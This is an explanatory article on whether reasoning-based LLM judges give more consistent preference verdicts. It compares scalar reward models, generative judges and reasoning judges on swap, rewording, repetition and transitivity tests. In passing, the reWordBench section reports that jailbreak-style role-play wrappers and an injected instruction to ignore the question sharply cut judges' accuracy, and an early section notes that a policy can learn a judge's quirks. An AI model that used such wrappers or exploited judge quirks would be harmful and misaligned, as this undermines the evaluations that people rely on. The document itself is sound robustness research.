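# Do reasoning-based judges give more consistent preference verdicts?

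## What are the judges being compared, and what counts as a consistent verdict?

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that evaluates other models' answers. It either picks the better of two answers to a question or scores a single answer. Developers use judges to test and train models because human readers are too slow and expensive to do either at scale. Some judges output only a number. Others write their verdict as text, and some of these write out their reasoning first. Whether that reasoning makes verdicts more consistent depends on which judges are compared and how consistency is defined.

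### Two uses for a preference verdict

Many questions have no answer key. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A third answer, C, could be "Octopus and blue whale, for example." All three are true, so a program that checks facts cannot rank them. A reader can still prefer A to B because B names three animals instead of two, or B to A because B says more.

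Preferences of this kind are one way to rank whole models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the practice because standard knowledge tests could barely distinguish a chat model that users liked from the base model it was built on. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer, casting about 30,000 votes in the first month. The study then used GPT-4 as the judge in place of the voters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

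The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask annotators to mark the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model to those marks. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, so the policy can learn any quirk in the judge.

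A judge compares different kinds of pairs when ranking models than when helping to train one. Ranking often sets a strong model against a weak one, which gives a far pair, meaning two answers of clearly different quality. In training, all the answers to a question come from the same policy, so most pairs are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test set for each case, with six answers per question. The answers come from six models of graded ability in the first set and all from Gemini-2.5-Flash in the second. Human researchers needed 7.3 minutes per comparison on the first set and 10.4 on the second.

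### Three kinds of judge

The scalar reward model, the oldest design, outputs a single number, the reward, and writes no text. It reads the question and one answer as a single string. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and the last token's list serves as a summary of the whole string. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a final linear layer, in effect a weighted sum, then turns that list into the reward.

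Annotators do not supply such numbers. They supply comparisons, so training needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's predicted probability that an annotator picks A is sigmoid(0.8), or about 69%. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss on this pair is 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if they picked B. If they picked B, the update lowers A's score and raises B's. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the probability at 69%, because it depends only on the difference. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the amount added can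 vary between questions, so a score of 0.8 on one question is not comparable with 0.8 on another.

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary ability to write. In its simplest form, it reads an instruction, the question and both answers in one prompt, then gives its verdict as a single token, A or B. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the verdict is whichever of the two letters has the higher probability. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge of this type by raising the probability of the letter that matched the annotators' choice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, instead applied a Bradley-Terry loss to the two letters, so generative judges and scalar models are not sharply distinct. But unlike a scalar model, this judge reads both answers together, so one of them has to come first.

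A reasoning judge starts from the same kind of prompt but writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives the verdict. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs its judge to first class the question as "reasoning" or "chat". For a mathematics or coding problem, the judge works out its own solution and checks both answers against it. For a chat question, such as the one about ocean animals, it drafts a list of weighted criteria, justifies the list, and compares the answers on each criterion. It ends with A or B in a fixed format that a program can extract.

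The verdict depends on all the text before it, and that text can vary. Mahan and colleagues print two chains of thought for the pair A and B. Their trained judge first marks A down for lack of detail, then notes that the user asked for two species and picks A. A judge without that training credits B with the more comprehensive list.

Hybrids exist too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a "semi-scalar" design that writes a critique and outputs a number beside it.

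### From prompted to trained reasoning

The first reasoning judges were ordinary chat models with an extra instruction. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had GPT-4 solve a problem independently before grading two answers to it, and its grading failures on a small set of mathematics questions fell from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. In 2024, researchers began to train judges on reasoning. Mahan and colleagues sampled chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B, kept those that ended in the annotators' choice, and fine-tuned the model on them. A variant also used the failed chains as negative examples.

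In 2025 several groups began training judges with reinforcement learning, the method that had produced long reasoning in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The judge writes a chain of thought and a verdict on a pair of answers where the better one is already known, and a simple rule scores the verdict. In *RM-R1*, the reward is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, avoided human labels by deliberately generating the worse answer, for instance by having a model answer a distorted version of the question. They also tried a stricter rule that rewards the judge only if it is right in both orders of the two answers, which trains it directly for consistency. Some methods first train the judge to imitate a stronger model's chains, but *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) needed no such examples. The chains also got longer. Hong, Yu and colleagues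 (2025), in *Think-RM*, described earlier generative reward models as using a few hundred tokens per chain and extended theirs to thousands. By 2026 Wu and colleagues were limiting the reasoning, with a judge that gives its verdict at the first token and reasons only when its probabilities indicate uncertainty.

The label "reasoning judge" covers both a chat model whose prompt has one extra sentence and a model that took weeks of specialised work to develop, so a result about the first may not hold for the second.

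### Pairwise judging, pointwise judging and ties

A pairwise judge compares two answers in one prompt. A pointwise judge scores each answer alone, and the higher score wins. Scalar reward models are pointwise, while generative judges can be either. Whitehouse and colleagues built both kinds of judge from the same data. Their pairwise judge takes a question with two answers and returns a chain of thought and a verdict, while their pointwise judge takes a question with one answer and returns a chain of thought and a score between 0 and 10. They trained the pointwise judge on the pairs alone, without correct scores, by rewarding it whenever it gave the better answer in a pair the higher score.

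Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments than pairwise judging when there are many answers. Six answers need six scores but 15 pairwise comparisons, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pointwise judging also gives each answer a number, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms take as input. Hong and colleagues get such a number from pairwise verdicts by averaging each answer's margin over the other answers to the same question. However, a judge that sees one answer at a time can miss a small difference that is obvious when the two are side by side.

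Some pairwise prompts let the judge declare a tie. A pointwise judge produces one whenever it gives two answers the same score, which is common on coarse scales. On a five-point scale, for example, two answers of different quality can both receive a 4 (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025, *TrustJudge*). When Whitehouse and colleagues used an off-the-shelf Llama-3.1-8B as a pointwise judge, it gave equal scores to the two answers in 25.1% of the pairs in one benchmark. Researchers also commonly run each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. A tie in a published table may therefore mean that the judge found the answers equal or that it contradicted itself.

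### Four tests of consistency

Each test changes something that should not matter, or checks whether separate verdicts fit together.

A **swap** test reverses the order of the two answers. If the judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, it fails on that pair. Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. In the ocean example, a judge that fails on A and B but passes on the other two pairs has a swap consistency of two thirds. Feng and colleagues instead report the share of failures. A judge that fails mostly in one direction has a position bias, meaning it systematically prefers the answer in one position. Failures can also be random, and a single swap isn't enough to distinguish random failures from position bias.

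A rewording test changes the judge's instruction but keeps the answers the same. A judge fails if it picks one answer when asked "Which answer is better?" and another when asked "Which is the stronger answer?" Changing only the wording is difficult. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts that it treats as equivalent, but one adds step-by-step instructions, which may change how the judge works as well as how the request sounds. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses more closely matched prompts, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", with the same two permitted replies.

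A **repetition** test runs the identical prompt again. Language models usually draw each token at random from their computed probabilities, so a judge may pick A on one run and C on the next. Repeat agreement is how often the verdicts match. It is also the baseline for the rewording test. If a judge's verdicts match on 95% of repeated prompts and 90% of reworded ones, rewording accounts for the five-point difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract in this way, but they don't interpret the result when repeat agreement is below 90%, because verdicts that already vary on identical prompts leave less agreement for rewording to reduce.

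**Transitivity** requires the verdicts on several answers to fit one ranking. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A violates it by forming a cycle. Ties can violate it too. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C, and a verdict for either one makes the three an intransitive triad. Feng and colleagues measure intransitivity as the smallest number of verdicts that must change to give a valid ranking, with ties allowed. In training under the averaging scheme of Hong and colleagues, if three answers form a cycle with equal margins, each averages zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

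Not every judge can fail every test.

| Judge | Swap | Rewording | Repetition | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | cannot fail | usually has no instruction to reword | cannot fail in normal use | cannot fail |
| Pointwise generative judge, one score per answer | cannot fail | can fail | can fail | fails only if near-equal scores count as ties |
| Pairwise generative judge | can fail | can fail | can fail | can fail |

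Treating near-equal scores as ties can make verdicts inconsistent. For example, if three answers score 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 and gaps of up to 0.5 count as ties, the first answer ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first.

### Consistency and accuracy

None of these tests measures whether the verdict is right. A judge that always picks the longer answer would give the same verdict in either order, under any wording and on every run, and its verdicts would form a perfect ranking. Bellibatlu and colleagues openly accept that a judge gets their top score of 1.0 if it is wrong on every item in the same way. The 2023 study reports that three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's swap consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but it does not conclude from this that the verdicts became more accurate.

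A judge can also be about equally accurate in both orders and still be inconsistent. The off-the-shelf Llama-3.1-8B, used as a pairwise judge on that same benchmark, was right on 54.7% of pairs in one order and 54.1% in the other, but right in both orders on only 30.2%. Two unrelated verdicts with those success rates would both be right on about 29.6% of pairs.

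## How do generative judges compare with scalar reward models?

A scalar reward model passes the swap and transitivity tests without any training for consistency, because it computes each answer's score r separately. The proof takes two lines:

- Order: r(A) depends only on the question and A, and r(B) only on the question and B, so exchanging their places changes neither number.
- Cycles: if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C), so C cannot beat A.

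### Guarantees that come with a score

The Bradley-Terry model constrains the probabilities as well. If a scalar model gives A a 69% chance of beating B, and B a 69% chance of beating C, each score gap is 0.8. The gap between A and C is then 1.6, so A must have an 83% chance of beating C. A pairwise judge has no such constraint. Mahan and colleagues present this freedom as the core of their method, since it lets the judge represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. It also means that nothing in the judge's design prevents it from contradicting itself.

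A scalar model guarantees only that its preferences don't depend on the order of the answers and don't form cycles. Its score can still change when someone paraphrases an answer, and it can rise with length, bullet points or any other feature that accompanied quality in the training data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained two scalar models from the same base, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on English preference pairs and the other on pairs in 13 other languages. They tested both on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a version containing a deliberate error, sometimes of a single word. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. Both models are order-independent and transitive,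 and they share a base and a design, so the difference in their susceptibility to length came from the training pairs.

A pointwise generative judge, like a scalar reward model, scores each answer without seeing the other, so the order of the answers can't affect its verdict. A judge that reads both answers before scoring each one can still favour whichever came first.

Verdicts are guaranteed to be transitive only if the judge scores each answer once and reuses that score. Suppose three equally good answers each receive a 6 or a 7 with equal probability, and the judge draws fresh scores for every comparison. A can then beat B by 7 to 6, B can beat C by 7 to 6, and C can beat A by 7 to 6. Cycles occur in about 3% of cases in this example, and ties produce further intransitive triads. Averaging several scores per answer makes the result more fine-grained and less noisy. The mean of 32 whole-number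 scores can take values 1/32 apart and has less than a fifth of the random error of a single score, but the judge has to write 32 chains of thought per answer.

### The same pairs, with and without reasoning

Mahan and colleagues trained scalar and generative models from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same preference pairs. After training on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general pairs, the scalar model, the judge that answers with a single letter and the best reasoning judge all scored around 73–74% on held-out pairs from the same set. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs from other sources, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the single-letter judge scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower still.

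The gap widened when the models were trained on narrower data from UltraInteract, which contains only mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the scalar model scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the same scalar model scored below chance, while the reasoning judge reached 87.2% and the single-letter judge 70.8%. The scalar model had apparently learned features that marked the better answer in UltraInteract but not elsewhere.

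Writing a chain of thought was not enough to produce these gains. A judge fine-tuned only on chains that reached the right verdict scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, about the same as the untrained base model with a reasoning prompt. The successful judge had also learned from chains that reached the wrong verdict. Another judge, trained on chains written with the right verdict already given, matched the best reasoning judge on pairs similar to its training data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench.

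The reasoning judge's scores also come from a majority of 32 votes. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. If the judge that scored 81.9% also gained 3.8 points from voting, a single chain would score about 78.1%, slightly below the judge that writes one letter. The result after UltraInteract training is more robust, because voting added 4.9 points on RewardBench, while the reasoning judge led the single-letter judge by 16 points on the reasoning part.

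Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with larger models and newer data, about 40,000 human-annotated pairs. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The generative method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to write a critique and then a score, did not work from that base but did work from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model already trained to reason. They concluded that the generative approach requires a model that thinks before it responds. Mahan and colleagues had succeeded with an ordinary 8B chat model and a different training method, so the requirement may come more from the reinforcement learning method than from generative judges in general.

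The best generative judge beat the best scalar model by 84.2% to 82.4% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct from incorrect answers, the margin was 75.1% to 73.7%. Averaging 32 scores raised the best generative figures to 85.5% and 78.6%. These are the best of several models of each kind, trained on different parts of the data. Training on all of it gives a cleaner comparison:

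| Part of RM-Bench | Scalar, 70B base | Generative, 49B reasoning base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6% | 73.7% | +0.1 |
| Mathematics | 82.7% | 91.4% | +8.7 |
| Code | 66.1% | 75.0% | +8.9 |
| Safety | 91.4% | 90.6% | −0.8 |
| Average | 78.5% | 82.7% | +4.2 |

Generative judges outperformed scalar models only in mathematics and code, where a judge can work out the answer and check it. The two did equally well on chat questions. Reasoning also didn't make the generative judge less susceptible to style. On the hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, the scalar model scored 71.9% and the generative judge 71.2%. When both were trained only on the multilingual pairs, the scalar model scored 80.0% on the hard pairs and the generative judge 75.1%.

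### Large gaps between benchmarks

Bigger differences appear in the results of Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, who introduced a two-step reasoning judge called Branch-and-Rethink. In the first step the judge selects a few criteria that matter for the question, from a list of nine, and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second it rereads both answers with those faults in mind and gives its verdict. The researchers compared it with published models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third preference benchmark, RMB, and timed some of the judges on two H100 graphics processors:

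| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 0.25 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 10.3 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | reasoning | 91.0% | 85.0% | 71.8% | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | reasoning | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% | 15.9 |

The 70B scalar model wins on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it scores 15 points below a reasoning judge a fifth of its size. Training a small model to reason did not always help. The reasoning judge JudgeLRM-7B averaged 64.3% over the three benchmarks, below every scalar model in the comparison. The general chat model GPT-4o scored 73.8% on RMB, ahead of every judge except the 14B Branch-and-Rethink model.

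The 15-point gap overstates what reasoning adds. Jiao and colleagues left Wang and colleagues' scalar models out of their comparison, although some NVIDIA researchers worked on both projects. The best of those models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which cuts the gap to 3.5 points. The Branch-and-Rethink judges were themselves trained on the HelpSteer3 pairs, among others.

Training data can change a scalar model's score substantially. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70B base as a scalar model on several datasets. The resulting models scored 73.6% on RM-Bench with one older dataset, 76.3% with the pairs INF-ORM's developers assembled, and 82.4% with the multilingual HelpSteer3 pairs. The 8.8-point spread is about twice the difference between scalar and generative judges trained on all of the HelpSteer3 data.

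The scalar model's 95.1% on RewardBench also deserves some doubt. In its mathematics pairs, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows the heading "# Answer", so a judge can choose correctly by format alone. Wang and colleagues consider RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest reward models because of such artefacts and because top scores leave little room for improvement.

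Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 cases in six subsets, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Outside the subset on ties, each case has one good answer and three bad ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. The two kinds of judge do different tasks on this benchmark. A scalar model scores the four answers separately, so their order cannot matter. *Beyond Rubrics* shows its generative judges all four answers in shuffled order, asks for the best and averages three runs. A judge could instead compare the answers in pairs, but its verdicts could then form a cycle with no best answer.

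### Rewritten questions and answers

The boxed answers suggest a direct test of whether scalar models depend on superficial features, which is to change those features and see whether the verdict changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs. One of them paraphrases the question and both answers, so the ocean question becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin". These changes alter the material being judged, whereas the rewording tests of generative judges alter the judge's instruction.

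The study covered seven scalar and three generative models, all near the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. It took the generative models' verdicts from the probabilities of the letters A and B. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model, from 91% to 75%. Skywork-Critic-70B, a much larger generative model, fell from 92% to 82%. Skywork also made an 8B generative model from Llama-3.1, the same family as its 8B scalar model, which allows a closer comparison:

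| Change | Skywork-Reward-8B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic-8B (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment "bad" on every line of the right program, "good" on every line of the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 97% → 21% |
| Each program followed by the other, which never runs | 93% → 15% | 97% → 62% |
| Formats of the two mathematics answers exchanged | 95% → 73% | 95% → 80% |
| Right answer placed before the question, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 79% |
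| Question in a simple letter-shift cipher | 91% → 66% | 92% → 77% |
| Random wrong letter in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 89% → 84% |

The generative model held up better than the scalar model against some changes but not others. With the comments, both failed almost completely. Among the other models, a 70B generative model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 91% to 8% when the researchers wrapped the question in a role-play text of the kind people use to make chatbots ignore their rules. A 20B scalar model's accuracy fell from 87% to 32% with the same text. Wu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model are brittle at all sizes. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

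They also found a partial repair for scalar models. For each training answer y with annotated score s, they generated a paraphrase y′ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here x is the question and α, set to 10, is the weight on the penalty. On the harder chat questions, the average loss of accuracy under all the changes fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. Most of those changes were not paraphrases, so the training carried over to distortions the model had never seen. On ordinary chat questions, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate on the original pairs (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on the altered ones (82.6% against 78.3%). A reward model can therefore be trained directly to score consistently, without any written reasoning.

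### Probabilities without text

Typed decision models are a newer kind of judge that can compare two answers without writing any text. Given an input and a question with a fixed set of options, the model returns a probability for each option in a single pass. Most are language models whose developers have replaced the text output. Perplexity Decider, for example, is the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a decision component instead. Unlike a scalar reward model, a typed decision model reads both answers together when judging a pair, so its verdict is not guaranteed to stay the same if the answers are swapped.

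Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared eight of these models with seven language-model judges in October 2026. The language-model judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Each test adds or alters a cue, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer. From the share of verdicts that change with the cue, the researchers subtract the share that change on plain repetition. The ranges below cover the eight typed decision models and the five language-model judges that date from 2026, with accuracy and repeat agreement measured on general user questions:

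| Measure | Typed decision models | Language-model judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65–78% | 72–80% |
| Repeat agreement | 90.5–100% | 90.7–98.2% |
| Verdicts changed by a swap, beyond repetition | up to 24% | at most 6% |
| Cost per 1,000 judgments | $0.02–0.20 | $0.31–7.28 |
| Seconds per judgment | 0.25–2.9 | 2.8–5.8 |

Six of the eight typed models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, and the typical one cost 37 times less than the typical 2026 language-model judge. But all eight had a position bias, despite instructions to ignore the order. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities necessarily removes that bias, but it doubles the cost and can still leave cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

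Swapping the order of the answers does not remove other biases. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the language-model judges. Padding the better answer with extra text biased all five of the 2026 language-model judges but only three typed models, so the models that write an explanation were not more robust on every test.

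Lukassen and colleagues sorted verdicts by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On general questions, the gap ranged from 7 to 25 percentage points across models. The worst model, Solar Decide, averaged 90% confidence but was right 67% of the time. Better-calibrated models did not tend to be less biased. Confidence still helped predict which verdicts would change. In most tests, cues flipped 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which also flipped confident verdicts.

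Two of the typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as a language-model judge. On general questions, Qwen repeated 91.1% of its verdicts and was right on 72%, while both typed models repeated 100% and were right on 75%. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts, beyond the changes seen on repetition, compared with 26% and 27% for the typed models. Qwen, which wrote explanations, was therefore less repeatable than the typed models but harder to sway with a false majority. The typed models had also been trained further for decisions and received their requests in a different form, so the results don't show which of these differences was responsible.

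### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Most of these studies change several things at once. In the HelpSteer3 comparison, the generative judge was built on a base model trained in reasoning, and its advantage was in mathematics and code, where such training usually helps most. That advantage could have come from the base model rather than the written critique. Separating the two effects would require a scalar model built from the same 49B base.

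*RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same labelled pairs. The generative model ranked answers significantly better, but it worked less well as a source of numerical rewards in reinforcement learning. Its better ranking may come entirely from reading both answers side by side, which the scalar model does not do, rather than from writing text. Reasoning also does not always make a generative judge more useful in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared two 4B judges, one that only answers and one that reasons first. After both judges were trained for the task, a policy trained on rewards from the answer-only judge reached a peak rating of 961, against 803 with the reasoning judge. Before that training, the reasoning judge had produced the higher peak.

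Generative judges and scalar models differ most in how much computation they use. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative judge needs more than 100 times as much computation per judgment as a scalar model, and that voting multiplies this by another 32. Some systems therefore combine the two and reserve reasoning for close pairs. None of the comparisons above gives scalar models a similar amount of computation, for instance by averaging many separately trained ones, so they cannot show how much of the reasoning judges' lead would remain if scalar models used more computation.

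## Does reasoning stop verdicts from flipping when the answers swap places?

Reasoning makes a judge's verdict flip much less often when the judge can work out which answer is correct. When the two answers are close in quality, the effect varies by model, and some judges flip less without reasoning first.

### How to read a flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs that fail the swap test, or 100% minus swap consistency. Uncertainty and position bias produce different ranges of flip rates.

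Take a judge with no position bias that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time it sees the pair. It flips if it picks the preferred answer in one order only:

flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.8 the judge flips on 32% of pairs. The rate can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when the judge is guessing.

Now take a judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer is in first place with probability q. It flips whenever it picks the same place twice:

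flip rate = q² + (1 − q)²

At q = 0.8 this judge flips on 68% of pairs, and its rate can't fall below 50%.

Most judges respond to both content and position. Let a be the probability that the judge picks answer X when X comes first, and b the probability that it picks X when X comes second. Write m for the average of a and b, and d for half the difference between them. If the two verdicts are independent draws, then:

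flip rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = 2m(1 − m) + 2d²

The term 2m(1 − m) comes from uncertainty and is at most 50%. Position bias adds 2d². A judge that picks X every time X comes first and 60% of the time when X comes second flips on 40% of pairs, compared with 32% for an unbiased judge with the same average preference. A flip rate above 50% therefore shows that order affects the verdicts, but a lower rate does not rule this out.

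*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested judges from four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared answers from the same four families to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order flipped the verdict on 55.4% of pairs overall, and on 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

Apart from a small number of ties, almost all of these flips favoured the answer in first place, which suggests that the judges were biased towards that place. Judges that were merely unsure would have favoured second place about as often. A judge that flips picks the same place twice per pair instead of picking each place once. If every flip had favoured first place, the judges would have picked the first answer in 77.7% of verdicts (the 55.4% that flipped plus half of the remaining 44.6%). They picked it in 77.8%.

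Allowing ties makes flip rates harder to interpret. A judge that calls every pair a tie never flips, but it can't help choose between answers. Awuni and colleagues excluded a fifth family from their main results partly for this reason, because its model, Falcon 40B, called a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts. Allowing ties also raises the maximum flip rate expected from random verdicts. A judge that picks A, B or a tie with equal probability disagrees with itself on two thirds of pairs, so only a flip rate above 67% is proof that order matters.

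The average preference for first place can also mislead. A judge that always picked the first answer in English and the second in French could show no preference on average, yet flip on every pair. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges favoured the first position, but the size of the effect varied with the language and the criterion. On every criterion except safety, the human annotators also preferred the answer labelled A, in 58–64% of the comparisons they did not call a tie. A judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time might therefore just be agreeing with them, and the only way to tell is to swap the answers and run the judge again.

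PRIMEAPE's swap test can't show whether reasoning prevents flips, because the judges gave verdicts without reasons. In separate tests, Mikhailov and colleagues asked for a written rationale before each verdict. This did not consistently improve agreement with the human annotators, and judges wrote rationales that supported their verdicts even where the annotators disagreed. A rationale that supports its verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict would stay the same if the answers swapped places.

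### The same model with thinking on and off

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen3 models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used the same prompt with and without Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought before its answer.

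For the swap test they used the 4B model and a sample of 1,000 cases from RewardBench. Swap consistency in each section of the benchmark was:

| RewardBench section | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| Chat Hard | 72.8% | 80.0% | +7.2 |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | +4.5 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 76.4% | 96.4% | +20.0 |
| Average | 83.4% | 91.3% | +7.9 |

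Thinking cut the average flip rate from 16.6% to 8.7%. Most of the improvement came from the mathematics and code section. Without that section, the average drop is 3.9 points.

In mathematics and code, thinking reduced the model's flips largely by making it more accurate. A judge that solves the problem has the same reason for its verdict in either order. When one answer is correct and the judge must choose, every flip contains exactly one wrong verdict, so the flip rate can't be more than twice the error rate. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy in this section from 77.1% to 96.1%, an error rate of 3.9%, so the model can flip on at most 7.8% of pairs.

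Chat Hard contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. Thinking raised accuracy there from 60.1% to 78.8%, but the model's verdict still flipped on a fifth of the pairs. The model was already consistent on 95% of ordinary chat pairs, so there was little room for improvement.

Jayarao and colleagues tested six biases, and thinking produced the second-largest gain in consistency when the answers swapped places. Thinking improved consistency by 9.6 points when they padded the worse answer with extra text, but by only 2.0 points when they attributed an answer to a named source such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

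Thinking does not make every small model a usable judge. Even with thinking on, the 0.6B model did worse than guessing on Chat Hard pairs (46.6% correct) and Safety pairs (48.1%). For the 4B model, thinking used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as answering directly. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt used seven to nine times as much and, on average, raised accuracy less than thinking did.

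The difference in average consistency is too large to be sampling error with 1,000 cases, but it comes from one small model on a benchmark with many far pairs. The test also didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated with the answers in the same order, so part of each flip rate may be random variation between runs.

### Close pairs are much harder

SAGE, the test suite of Feng and colleagues, has an easy set of mostly far pairs and a hard set of close pairs like those in training. Both sets use the same 650 questions, taken from RewardBench 2 and real chatbot conversations. In each set, every question has six answers, and a judge compares every pair of them in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts.

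SAGE measures flips with intra-pair instability (IPI), the share of answer pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, averaged over questions. The judge may pick either answer or declare a tie, and a tie in one order with a win in the other counts as a change.

In the main test, the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction to give only the verdict. The table shows the share of pairs that failed for nine of the thirteen judges and for human annotators:

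| Judge | Easy set, explanation | Easy set, verdict only | Hard set, explanation | Hard set, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 10.6% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 14.2% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
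| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Humans | 14.5% | – | 33.2% | – |

Every judge was far less consistent on the hard set. With explanations, the thirteen judges flipped their verdicts on an average of 41.3% of pairs, compared with 14.7% on the easier set. The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators and a sample of 50 questions. Different annotators saw the two orders, so we can't tell from these figures how often one person would change their mind, because they include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

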